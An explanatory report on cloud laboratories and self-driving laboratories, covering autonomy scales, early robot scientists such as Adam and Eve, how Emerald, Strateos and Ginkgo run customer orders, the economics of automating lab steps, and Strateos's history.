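# Cloud laboratories and self-driving labs as substitutes for human hands in experimental science

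## What cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories are

Cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories let scientists run experiments without standing at the bench. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers who specify every step through software. In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. Biologists, chemists and materials scientists use both to save labour and to keep instruments working through the night. An AI system can design an experiment but cannot physically perform it, so what it can do in the physical sciences depends partly on whether it can rent or direct an automated laboratory.

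Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. A common explanation is that seeing and grasping evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve, so the skills people find effortless are harder to build into machines.

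### What hands do in an experiment

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug switches on a particular gene in human cells. When a gene is on, the cell copies it into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. So the biologist treats some cells with the drug, breaks them open and measures how much of that RNA they contain. The written method fits on a page or two.

At the bench, someone unpacks a delivery of frozen reagents and stores them before they thaw. Someone weighs powders to make solutions, pipettes cells and drug into a plastic plate with 96 small wells, and carries the plate to an incubator. A day later, the same person checks under a microscope that the cells are alive and free of mould. Extracting the RNA requires more pipetting, repeated uncapping and recapping, and loading a centrifuge so that it balances. A person then seals the plate and checks it for bubbles before an instrument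 makes the measurement by heating and cooling the samples and reading a fluorescent signal. Afterwards, someone clears the waste, cleans up and, if necessary, repairs the instrument.

The written list of steps is the protocol. Each basic action in it, such as transferring a liquid, heating, spinning or measuring, is a unit operation, a term from chemical engineering. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023) uses the term more broadly. It treats a self-driving laboratory as a loop of synthesis and analysis unit operations, and says a whole laboratory can count as one unit operation inside a larger one. This report uses the term only for basic actions, because those are the actions people do by hand.

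Coverage is the share of methods, steps or whole protocols that a laboratory can run, and the figure depends heavily on which of these is counted. A laboratory that can automate 29 of the 30 steps in a protocol covers 97 per cent of the steps, but it does not cover the protocol if coverage requires completing the work without human help. An unattended run is one that finishes without anyone touching the samples or equipment.

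Pipetting was among the easier actions to mechanise. A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between wells or tubes, and many ordinary laboratories own one. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* uses it as the example of the lowest of five levels of automation, at which a machine does single tasks and people do most of the work. A work cell automates more. It is a group of instruments linked by a robotic arm or track and run by one scheduler, so that a plate can travel from liquid handler to incubator to reader without anyone carrying it.

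### Who decides and who does the work

Scientists could pay others to do their bench work long before cloud laboratories existed, by hiring a company called a contract research organisation. The client brings a question or a target, and the company's scientists plan the experiments and perform them with whatever machines they have.

Customers of a cloud laboratory specify the details of their experiments themselves. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described cloud laboratories as an evolution of this older trade and reported one chief executive's view that they differ from it because customers keep control of the exact specification. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field and its policy implications, reserve the term for a remotely controlled service that executes its subscribers' detailed commands, submitted as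 code. The laboratory returns the results to the customer and does not act on them itself, which is why *Asynchronous parallel Bayesian optimization for AI-driven cloud laboratories* called the cloud laboratories of 2021 largely "open-loop".

None of these definitions excludes human staff. Ireland (2022), in *What are Cloud Labs?*, explains that customers hand over all the benchwork, from preparing samples to cleaning and maintenance, and that teams of technicians still do the parts robots cannot. Tobias and Wahab add that technicians also do the tasks that are not worth automating, in as "robot-like a fashion as possible". In this hybrid execution, machines run part of the protocol and technicians run the rest, following instructions from software. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, explicitly allow for staff in their definition of an automated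 biological laboratory, provided they mainly support machine-generated protocols and maintenance and do not make independent experimental decisions.

In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiments to run. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts: automated instruments, an AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and manages the data. Together they run a closed loop, repeatedly choosing, running and analysing experiments with no person deciding in between. In the example of the drug and the gene, the software might try eight doses, fit a curve to the RNA measurements, pick the next eight doses where the curve is least certain, and repeat until the result stops changing. A person still chooses the drug, the gene and the range of doses. Under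 King's definition in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a self-driving laboratory works within a defined experimental domain, whereas an "AI Scientist" would also form and revise the hypotheses.

Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. Bose's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* lists Arctoris among commercial remote laboratories, but the company is also a contract research organisation with a remotely operated platform. A cloud laboratory can also supply the machinery for a self-driving one. In work published in 2024, Philip Romero's group, then at the University of Wisconsin, wrote software that chose which enzyme variants to test next, and the cloud laboratory Strateos made and measured them.

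An AI without a body can be the customer of a cloud laboratory, which already has the machinery and technicians and receives its orders as software. Smith and colleagues' definition applies whether a human or an AI designed the experiment. The AI can also make the decisions in a self-driving laboratory built around one kind of problem. A cloud laboratory offers more variety than such a purpose-built system, which usually does one narrow thing, but it relies more on people.

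### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade these laboratories on scales adapted from those for self-driving cars. The older scales use a single set of levels, from assisted operation at level 1 to full autonomy at level 5. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science*, a 2024 review by Tom and colleagues, proposed two separate scales, one for how much of an experiment's physical work machines do (hardware autonomy) and one for how much of the choice and interpretation of experiments they do (software autonomy).

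The software scale uses two terms. The search space is the set of allowed variables and values, for instance every dose between zero and some maximum combined with every exposure time up to three days. Experiment selection is the choice of points within that space. Tobias and Wahab summarize the levels as follows.

| Level | Hardware autonomy | Software autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the experiment by hand | People set the search space and select the experiments |
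| 1 | Machines do an isolated task or experiment | Software selects the experiments for a single cycle |
| 2 | Machines do several tasks in succession, forming a workflow | Software selects the experiments over repeated closed-loop cycles |
| 3 | Machines do everything except restocking, resetting and maintenance | Software also sets the search space |

A grid then turns each pair of levels into a combined level from 0 to 5. Combined level 4 needs at least level 2 on both scales, and combined level 5 needs level 3 on both. A laboratory where people select every experiment cannot exceed combined level 2, however good its robots are. But a laboratory with no physical automation can also reach that level if software directs its staff through repeated cycles. These laboratories are very different for an AI that needs physical work done, so the two separate scores are more useful than the combined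 one.

Level 3, the top of the hardware scale, is the "automated laboratory", but its definition still leaves restocking, resetting and maintenance to people. "Fully automated" in this literature means that no one handles the samples while an experiment runs. A laboratory can meet that standard even if someone comes in every morning to fill the tip racks, empty the waste and free a stuck plate. The scale sets no limit on how often that person may come, and "resetting" could cover anything from pressing a button to rebuilding half the setup. Tobias and Wahab describe humans maintaining the machine and replenishing its supplies even at the top of the older single ladder. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, object that current designs often presuppose near-perfect automation, with robotic arms hard-coded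 on the assumption that every object is in its exact place.

The scale also doesn't measure breadth. A machine that runs one protocol flawlessly can score 3 for hardware, while a work cell that runs fifty protocols but needs a technician to move plates between two of its instruments scores lower. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that sells autonomous laboratories, includes breadth in the rival set of levels it describes in *What is an autonomous lab?*. Level 1 means running a single protocol from end to end without human monitoring, level 2 means running tens of different protocols at once, and level 5 requires a laboratory that can handle the large majority of possible experiments in a field, with more than a hundred pieces of equipment in one setup. Ginkgo has a commercial interest in defining the top level as a very large installation, but breadth seems right to measure if the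 aim is to replace human hands in general.

Grades also depend on who assigns them. Tobias and Wahab put a well-known mobile robot chemist, which moves about a laboratory operating the instruments, at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives* puts a mobile robotic chemist at level 4. There is more agreement about level 5, the highest level. Tobias and Wahab knew of no level 5 system in 2025, and *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications*, a review from August 2026, calls that level unattainable for now. However, it takes that judgement from the 2024 review, so it adds little new evidence.

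Tobias and Wahab consider software autonomy more important to science than hardware autonomy, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a human worker could not, whereas the ideas behind the experiments determine how fast a field moves. This is a fair argument for a university department with students to do the bench work. An AI working without people has no one to do that work, so the hardware score sets the limit.

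### From early closed loops to commercial services

Tobias and Wahab trace the first published closed-loop laboratories to chemistry in the 1980s. A system reported in 1982 separated mixtures of organic compounds by liquid chromatography, in which a solvent carries a mixture through a packed column and the components emerge at different times. It analysed each result and adjusted the blend of solvents to improve the separation. In 1988 another team reported a robotic arm paired with a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs. The system ran reactions between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules, measured the yield, and raised it by changing the reaction time or the quantity of acid. Both systems meet the modern criteria for level 3 on the single ladder. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow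 and colleagues, presumably because he does not count the earlier systems' simpler optimising routines as AI.

Activity declined in the 1990s along with funding for AI. It revived in biology with Adam, a machine that King's team commissioned at Aberystwyth University at the end of 2005 and reported on in 2009. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes it in detail. Adam was in effect a large work cell in which three robotic arms served a freezer, three incubators, liquid handlers, two plate readers, a centrifuge and a plate washer, all inside a plastic enclosure. Its task was to find the genes for "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which biologists knew the yeast had without knowing which genes encoded them.

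The software started from a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each orphan enzyme, it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and proposed the closest matches as candidates. It then designed experiments to test the candidates. If a candidate gene encoded the enzyme, a yeast strain lacking that gene should grow differently when given particular nutrients. The robots grew such strains with and without the nutrients, alongside normal yeast, and the plate readers tracked growth by how cloudy each well became. Adam could start up to 1,000 of these small experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

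Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The team checked three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also found an error. One gene that Adam had linked to an enzyme encodes part of a signalling protein, which could explain the growth pattern equally well, and the metabolic model did not include that kind of signalling.

Adam's designers intended people only to supply yeast strains and consumables; *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* adds equipment maintenance to these tasks. This closely fits the definition of hardware level 3, but for a single type of experiment. Sparkes and colleagues reported that humans were still better at noticing flawed plasticware, instrument faults and misplaced plates, and they did not consider the machine cost-effective compared with human scientists.

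A second machine, Eve, followed in 2009 and was used for drug screening. Eve tested part of a compound library, fitted a model relating chemical structure to activity, and used the model to choose the next batch, whereas an ordinary screen tests every compound. In 2015 the team reported that this method had identified the compound TNP-470 as a lead against malaria. King now presents Adam as the ancestor of AI Scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. The second claim is generous, since he led both projects and the 1988 chemistry system had already run a similar closed loop. Several later systems have reached Adam's grade, including A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

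Commercial cloud laboratories, by contrast, began in the 2010s as a way to share expensive equipment. Proto (2015) reported the launch that year of Transcriptic, which rented out time in robotic laboratories by the hour. Emerald Cloud Lab sold remote access by subscription. Interest grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists could not enter their own buildings. But according to Ginkgo Bioworks, people still did the overwhelming majority of experimental work by hand in 2025.

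Larger public funding has followed. In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $380 million over four years for 20 teams to build a national network of laboratories that outside users can program remotely, using AI-enabled workflows they design themselves.

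## How a remote commercial laboratory carries out an experiment

Emerald Cloud Lab publishes the manual for its ordering software, so outsiders can follow an order through the laboratory. The company began inside Emerald Therapeutics, a drug developer that started in 2010 with a larger research programme than it could afford to run in the usual way. The developer built a software-run laboratory for itself and made it a separate company in 2016, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *No Shortcuts to the Lab of the Future*.

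Suppose the biologist with the drug and the gene now suspects that the drug has broken down after six months in a freezer. High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) can test this, using a pump to force the solvent through a column and a detector to record each component as a peak. A degraded drug would give a smaller main peak and some new ones.

### One order at Emerald, from parcel to data

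A biologist ordering an experiment from Emerald Cloud Lab first registers the shipment in the company's software, prints ID stickers for the sample tubes, and mails the tubes to its receiving department in Austin, Texas, according to Emerald's *ShipToECL*. Emerald's staff unpack the parcel, because robots cannot yet do this, and can move the samples into a different container on request. The biologist doesn't have to ship everything. Arias and Taylor, who moved part of their DNA research at Carnegie Mellon University to Emerald, note in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* that manufacturers can often send custom DNA there directly and that Emerald already stocks many common solutions.

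The biologist then writes the protocol in a point-and-click application or in code, using Symbolic Lab Language, which Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab* describes as a specialised extension of the general-purpose Wolfram Language. Each procedure is a function, and customers string functions together to make longer experiments.

Software handles the next few stages. It checks the order and returns an error message if any settings cannot work. Arias and Taylor found that this catches most of customers' mistakes, although a setting that is possible but unwanted can get through. The laboratory also needs the right materials and a working instrument. Smith and Hou, who are company engineers, write in *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS* that Emerald has automated its inventory checks, instrument tests and scheduling, and runs about 5,000 routine scripts a week. If the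 protocol needs a sample that no supplier sells but another Emerald site has, staff ship it over.

The software queues accepted orders according to which reagents and instruments are free and which steps depend on which samples. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol, HPLC]*, the manual's page on HPLC records, lists separate dates for entering the backlog, joining the queue, starting and finishing. It also describes a priority setting that gives an order a chosen start date, dedicated operation throughout and no interruptions from other protocols. An ordinary order presumably shares technicians with other orders and may have to wait partway through.

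Next, a technician sets up the run by hand, following instructions on a screen mounted on a trolley. The technician fetches the tubes, solvents and column and loads them onto the instrument. According to Emerald Cloud Lab, robots still cannot reliably handle delicate labware, move large bottles of solution around the laboratory or load samples onto instruments, all of which HPLC can involve. The equipment in the record includes a syringe for pulling air bubbles out of the solvent lines, which the technician presumably also does by hand. If the samples need diluting or mixing first, a liquid handler can do some of that work. Just before the run, Emerald records the volume of each solvent and photographs it, which gives the customer some of the information a scientist would get by looking at the bottle.

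The instrument then runs without an operator, injecting the samples in a programmed sequence along with blanks (liquid without any drug, to measure the background signal) and standards (samples with known properties), and flushing the column. When it finishes, software uploads the measurements to the customer's account, together with each stage's start and end times and logs such as gas supply pressure. If a technical fault ended the run early and Emerald repeated it, the record links to the repeat run.

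The last stage again needs human hands, because someone has to take each leftover blank and standard to the freezer or the waste. The record lists a storage condition for each one or marks it for disposal. Customers can also ask for their samples back. Arias and Taylor have to get their DNA structures back by post and do the imaging themselves, because Emerald offered no fluorescence or atomic force microscopy when they were writing.

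Emerald advertises its facility as highly automated, but its co-founder D.J. Kleinbaum called a cloud laboratory "semi-automated" in an interview with Strachan (2023) in *The Analytical Lab of 2050*. Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time* says that Emerald's staff conduct the experiments. In the HPLC order, the machines do the measuring and nearly all the record-keeping, while people do most of the moving. This hybrid execution is by design, and the laboratory has a standard way of giving work to technicians.

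### What the code has to specify

A journal article might describe the whole experiment in one sentence: "We compared fresh and stored drug by HPLC on a C18 column, using a gradient of acetonitrile in water." C18 is a common column packing, and a gradient is a gradual change in the solvent mixture. An experienced chemist could work from that sentence, but a cloud laboratory could not. The invented fragment below simplifies the setting names but follows the form of a call to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC* function.

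```
ExperimentHPLC[
  {"drug, fresh", "drug, stored 6 months"},
  NumberOfReplicates -> 3,
  InjectionVolume    -> 10 Microliter,
  SampleTemperature  -> 5 Celsius,
  Column             -> "C18, 150 mm",
  ColumnTemperature  -> 40 Celsius,
  BufferA            -> "water",
  BufferB            -> "acetonitrile",
  GradientB          -> {{0 Minute, 5 Percent}, {15 Minute, 95 Percent}},
  FlowRate           -> 1 Milliliter/Minute,
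  DetectorWavelength -> 254 Nanometer,
  Blank              -> "water",
  LeftoverSamples    -> Freezer
]
```

The two names in the second line refer to particular tubes in Emerald's inventory, each with its own ID. The gradient line sets the pump to raise the share of acetonitrile from 5 to 95 per cent over 15 minutes. The journal sentence omits that rate, along with the volume injected, both temperatures, the flow rate, the detector setting, the number of repeats, the blank and what happens to leftover material. At the bench, a chemist decides these from habit or leaves the instrument as the last user set it. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019), in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, point out that laboratories often teach their methods by demonstration, so written protocols can be ambiguous to anyone who has not seen the demonstration.

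Emerald's full record for an HPLC run has many more fields than this fragment, including one for the adhesive film that covers the sample plate. Customers don't have to fill in every field, since the software can choose suitable settings or take them from an earlier protocol. This makes ordering much easier, but it leaves some of the experimental decisions to the software. A customer who accepts a default without understanding it is not much better off than a reader of the journal sentence.

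Instructions that rely on judgement are harder to convert. Someone following a written protocol may have to mix a powder until it dissolves, which they judge by looking at the tube. Emerald's version of this instruction has a yes-or-no setting for mixing until dissolved and a maximum mixing time. A person or a sensor still has to check whether any powder is left.

Scientists also make checks that no protocol mentions. These checks are so habitual that researchers stop noticing them, according to Arias and Taylor, who realised how much they had relied on them only when they could no longer stand at the bench. An automated procedure can miss a problem that anyone in the room would have seen, unless the customer includes a check for it. Arias and Taylor give the example of monitoring the pressure inside a pipette to find out whether the liquid transferred properly.

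The fragment doesn't indicate who or what performs each step. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the LAB* presents this as an advantage, because customers can script manual techniques, such as weighing solids, preparing stock solutions and freeze-drying, in the same way as robotic ones. An AI writing the order could therefore plan and run a complete experiment without finding out how much of it technicians did by hand.

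### Transcriptic's closed work cells

Transcriptic, which later became Strateos, tried to keep people away from the samples during an experiment. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein describe its laboratory as a series of sterile work cells. Each held basic equipment such as liquid handlers, refrigerators, an incubator, a plate reader and thermocyclers, which heat and cool samples in a programmed cycle. A robotic arm moved materials between them. By 2022 Strateos was also using magnetic conveyors to carry samples to the correct work cell.

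Customers wrote their protocols in the programming language Python. Transcriptic's software converted them into Autoprotocol, a format the company had developed to control its equipment. Autoprotocol uses JSON, a standard text format for structured data that both people and programs can read. The results included readings from every instrument in the run, which made it easier to find out why an experiment had failed.

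An experiment could run entirely in one work cell only if that work cell contained everything the experiment needed. Transcriptic's equipment suited common work with cells and DNA, whereas Emerald was stronger in chemical analysis, with instruments for HPLC and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Strateos later concentrated on predefined workflows in drug discovery, cell and gene therapy, and synthetic biology, which give customers less freedom than the word "programmable" suggests. Arias and Taylor reported that the company then shifted its focus to building cloud laboratories at customers' sites. Strateos has since closed.

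Closed cells still need people. PharmTech's *Accelerating Scientific Research Using the Cloud* proposes a standard for cloud laboratories in which people are needed only to move samples between storage and the work cells. A laboratory that met this standard would need someone at the start and end of each run, but that person would not have to stay nearby, and one technician could look after several cells.

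### Ginkgo's carts and its AI estimator

Ginkgo Cloud Lab, which opened in March 2026, is meant to keep the robotic arms of a work cell while making it easier to add instruments. Each cart holds an instrument and a robotic arm. A magnetic levitation track carries samples between carts, and the arms move them between the track and the instruments. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported more than 70 instruments at launch, for sample preparation, liquid handling, measurement, storage and incubation.

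Ginkgo can extend its range by adding a cart, without rebuilding an enclosed robotic work cell. In October 2026, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced the integration of its high-content imaging instrument, an automated microscope that photographs large numbers of cells, into Nebula, Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. Imaging was one of the main gaps that Arias and Taylor found at Emerald.

Ginkgo and Emerald also handle orders differently. A scientist submits a protocol to Ginkgo in ordinary language, and an AI agent called EstiMate immediately assesses whether the company's current equipment can run it and gives a price. An Emerald customer has to learn the software before finding out which parts of a method will work. Arias and Taylor assumed that Emerald could run agarose gels, a routine way of separating DNA by size, with their own choice of buffer, but found that this was not possible on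 the instrument and that there was no quick workaround. An early, correct answer on feasibility could save a customer weeks.

A customer who describes an experiment in ordinary language may leave out details such as an injection volume or a mixing speed, and someone or something at Ginkgo then has to choose them before a robot can act. Ginkgo invites scientists to submit protocols "for development" on its system, and it sells the cloud laboratory through its contract research services. A customer who leaves the details to Ginkgo is therefore using something between a cloud laboratory and a contract research organisation.

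Ginkgo planned to move all its research services onto Nebula in 2026 and close its traditional benches. The plan relies on machines more than Emerald has, but it does not prove that the carts can replace the benches. The design has at least attracted another buyer. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo, which previously used Ginkgo as an outside research partner, is buying a cart-based laboratory for its new site in Waltham, Massachusetts.

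### Fewer people or more methods

| | Transcriptic, later Strateos | Emerald Cloud Lab | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Closed work cells with a basic set of equipment | Many separate instruments | Carts along a track |
| What moves samples between instruments | Robotic arms, later also conveyors | Mainly technicians | Robotic arms and the track |
| How customers order | Python, which software converts to Autoprotocol | Symbolic Lab Language or a point-and-click application | Ordinary language, which EstiMate assesses |
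| Status in late 2026 | Closed | Open | Open and adding instruments |

To join a work cell, an instrument has to accept samples from a robotic arm, in a container the arm can grip, and respond to the same scheduler as the other instruments. Many good instruments do not meet these conditions. A technician can carry a tube between any two instruments, so Emerald can buy and use almost any instrument. Arias and Taylor give this as the reason for the hybrid design, in which human operators make up for procedures that have no automated alternative and for machines that cannot work together on one network.

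A cloud laboratory needs a wide range of instruments because one missing method can make the rest of the laboratory useless for a particular protocol. Blackburn (2022), in *What are the criteria of a true cloud laboratory?*, argues that posting samples back and forth in the middle of a method would be intolerably slow. Blackburn, who was Emerald's head of business development, says that a drug company's research department needs 250 instrument models. He adds that a cloud laboratory should accept any type of container, since otherwise customers would need their own laboratory just to move samples into the right tubes. Emerald has an obvious interest in defining a "true" cloud laboratory as one that resembles its own, but the point about containers is a good one, because standard plates suit robots and much of science uses other containers.

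Emerald's published counts of its equipment vary. Castellanos (2021) reported about 190 types of instrument, the company's website lists over 200 models, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case*, about a customer's work in 2024, gives more than 240 types. *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (Frezza and Kleinbaum, 2026), a manual by the company's founders, reports that over 400 models work with the language and that more than a million protocols had been run by 2025. The figure of 400 may include models at other sites or ones that Emerald no longer uses. Ginkgo's figure of 70 is for a "fleet" of instruments and could include several of the same model, so the gap in methods may be wider than the gap in these counts. All of these figures come from the operators themselves.

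A laboratory with many instruments can still be slow. Arias and Taylor often found that Emerald had only one instrument that could perform a particular procedure, which limits how many of those experiments can run at once. They also lost valuable samples to software errors and to mishandling by operators. When a result looked wrong, neither they nor Emerald's staff could always tell whether the science, a machine or a person was responsible, and they had to repeat the experiment many times to find out.

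The main drawback of the hybrid design is the human labour it requires. Pragma Bio, a startup described in an Emerald case study, wanted to improve a method for detecting natural compounds with liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. In the first quarter of 2024, it ran 1,208 samples. Its own scientists spent about 18 hours writing code, and Emerald's technicians spent about 578 hours in the laboratory, or nearly half an hour per sample. The 32-fold amplification of Pragma's work that Emerald reports is the technicians' hours divided by the scientists' hours, so it measures how much of the work Pragma handed over, mostly to other people.

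Pragma may well have made a good choice. Emerald estimates that the instruments would have cost the startup nearly a million dollars, and the cloud laboratory let it test hundreds of combinations of temperature, pressure and voltage in one quarter.

### Emerald's throughput comparison

Emerald's best-known figures exclude those technicians. Emerald Cloud Lab's *The Fastest & Most Cost Effective Way for Startups to Obtain Experimental Data* describes a hypothetical startup with two founders, two scientists and four technicians. By its estimate, they would process 8,880 analytical samples a year in a traditional laboratory. With Emerald, the founders and scientists would process 46,620 without the technicians, over five times as many, and annual staff costs would fall from $802,000 to $480,000. The comparison has no row for the price of the Emerald subscription. Emerald offers the underlying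 study on request.

The advantage is smaller in the company's other comparisons. For the largest startup in the same set, it is just under fourfold (155,400 samples against 39,960). For academics, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* gives 7,064 samples a year per scientist against 2,220 in a traditional laboratory, about threefold.

The startup figures also seem to be based on 2,220. Four technicians at 2,220 samples each make 8,880, and 46,620 is 21 times 2,220. The traditional and cloud figures for the larger startups are whole multiples of 2,220 too. Real sample counts would almost never follow this pattern, so these are probably estimates from a model that assumes a fixed rate of work per person.

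Pragma's hours allow a rough correction. At nearly half an hour of technician time per sample, 46,620 samples would take about 22,300 hours, or about 11 technicians working full time for a year. Each would handle about 4,200 samples, almost twice the 2,220 that Emerald assumes for a technician in a traditional laboratory. If Pragma's rate is even roughly typical, most of the fivefold increase comes from shifting work to technicians employed by Emerald. The true gain could be larger, because Pragma was developing a difficult method and routine analysis may need less handling.

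## Why operators automate some steps and leave others to people

Laboratories leave some steps to people because no machine can do them reliably, which is why Emerald's technicians unpack parcels. They leave others because automating them would cost more than it saved, which probably explains much of the handwork in ordinary laboratories. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, a 2026 essay based on conversations with company founders and automation engineers, concludes that unlimited engineers could probably automate nearly everything in an average biology laboratory. In their experience, whether a task suits a robot depends more on how often it will be repeated than on the movements involved.

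*Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* cites an older text-mining study in which 89 per cent of life science articles included at least one manual protocol that had an automated alternative. The share of the work that machines could have done may be lower, since one such protocol was enough for an article to count.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that one run of a protocol costs h by hand. Automating the protocol costs F to set up, and each automated run then costs r. N runs therefore cost N × h by hand and F + N × r by machine, and automating pays when

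N > F / (h − r)

In a hypothetical laboratory, automating a step costs $40,000 to set up and cuts the cost of each run from $60 by hand to $20. The laboratory needs 1,000 runs to recover the set-up cost. If it stops after 500, it has spent $50,000 on work that would have cost $30,000 by hand.

The cost of an automated run, r, includes the time people spend loading, restocking and watching the machine. If that time raises r to $50 for the robot in the example, the break-even point moves from 1,000 runs to 4,000. If r reaches h, the cost of a run done by hand, automation never saves money.

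Most of the set-up cost is skilled labour. An engineer preparing a liquid handler has to program every transfer and record the exact position and dimensions of each plate and tip rack. The engineer also tunes by trial and error how fast the machine draws up and releases each liquid, because a thick liquid such as glycerol behaves very differently from water. *Heuristics for lab robotics* assumes 40 hours of this work at $100 an hour for a moderately complex protocol, or $4,000. That comes to 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs but $80 a run over 50, which is more than the total cost of a manual run in the example above.

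The machine costs another $40,000 to $100,000, but many laboratories have already paid for one. The essay's author visited several well-funded startups with large liquid handlers that hardly anyone used. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that preparing each new protocol can deter scientists from using a robot their laboratory already owns.

The rule leaves out benefits other than lower costs. Testing 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations means filling 80,000 wells accurately, which few people could do without mistakes. A laboratory might reasonably automate that work even if human labour were cheaper.

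### Exploratory research and the cost of changing a protocol

N includes only the runs that can share a set-up. In exploratory research, scientists change the experiment in response to results, often after a handful of runs. Suppose a laboratory performs 1,000 runs a year but changes the protocol every 50 runs, and each change costs $4,000 to set up. It would spend $80,000 on set-up to save $40,000 on the runs. A drug screen is much easier to automate because the compounds change while most of the procedure stays the same.

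Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, calls this the "high-mix, low-volume" problem in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. A cloud laboratory can partly solve it by combining orders. If 20 customers each need 50 runs of the same measurement, the operator gets its 1,000 runs. This works only for steps that many customers want in much the same form. King likewise considers cloud laboratories best suited to protocols that customers can build from an established set of operations.

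AI could also lower F by writing the control code. Synthace, Briefly Bio and Tetsuwan Scientific sell software that turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for machines. According to *Heuristics for lab robotics*, the hope is to cut the engineer's 40 hours to one hour or even a minute. At one hour, F would fall from $4,000 to $100. With a saving of $40 a run, automation would pay for itself after three runs instead of 100. It could then be worth automating even a protocol that a scientist expects to change next week.

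That calculation assumes software can replace nearly all the set-up work, but someone still has to put the plates in place and test the settings with real liquids. If that physical work takes ten of the 40 hours, F cannot fall below $1,000, and the break-even point cannot fall below 25 runs. Even so, many more experiments would be worth automating.

A laboratory manager who commented on the essay reported getting two to three times as much done per week after two weeks with an AI agent, which had begun to write cloning protocols and working Python scripts. But most of the reported gains came from planning and record-keeping, and the manager estimated that carrying out the experiment accounts for only 5 per cent of what makes laboratory work succeed. For a laboratory like that, making robots easier to program may matter less than help with everything else.

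### The rise and closure of Strateos

Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in 2012. According to Craft's company profile, *Transcriptic*, the company promised an alternative to the long sales process, high prices and slow turnaround of contract research organisations. Strateos' *News and Media* records that Transcriptic raised $13.4 million in November 2016 and that the drug company Eli Lilly chose it in July 2018 to oversee a robotic laboratory in San Diego.

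In June 2019 Transcriptic merged with 3Scan, which used automated imaging to make three-dimensional pictures of tissue. The combined company, named Strateos, announced $16.5 million of new investment with the merger. The San Diego laboratory, which Eli Lilly had designed as part of a $90 million expansion in the city, opened in January 2020. Eli Lilly (2020) described it as the first cloud laboratory to combine automated chemistry and biology in a closed loop, so that customers could design a compound, make it, test it and use the result to design the next one.

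Strateos raised another $56 million in June 2021. A month later it began selling its software to companies that wanted to automate their own laboratories. Bio-IT World's *Strateos Makes Cloud Lab Software Available to In-House Labs* (2021) reported that Strateos then had two remote laboratories totaling just over 14,000 square feet. The Lilly laboratory covered 11,500 square feet, so about four-fifths of the space Strateos offered to customers seems to have belonged to one drug company.

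In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing and installing cloud laboratories at clients' sites. It attributed the change to growing demand from drug companies, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) repeated that explanation. Strateos had just completed multimillion-dollar design projects for two of the 20 largest biopharmaceutical companies. It had also reorganised its staff and was hiring installers, but it did not disclose whether it had cut other jobs.

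There appears to be no public announcement of Strateos's closure, and no solid source gives a date or a cause. *Heuristics for lab robotics* states that the company "folded in 2023" but cites no source for the date, though the closure itself is credible because the author spoke to Hodak. Craft lists Transcriptic as closed, but as a subsidiary and without a date, so the entry may only reflect the merger. But *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a March 2026 post, still describes Strateos as running two laboratories in California, and King's August 2026 review still gives it as an example of a commercial cloud laboratory.

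Lilly had sold at least the San Diego laboratory by then. Arctoris (2024), a contract research organisation, announced in September 2024 that it had bought most of the laboratory and moved it to Oxford, while SpiroChem had acquired the chemistry platform. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris* also reported the sale, which came four years after the laboratory opened.

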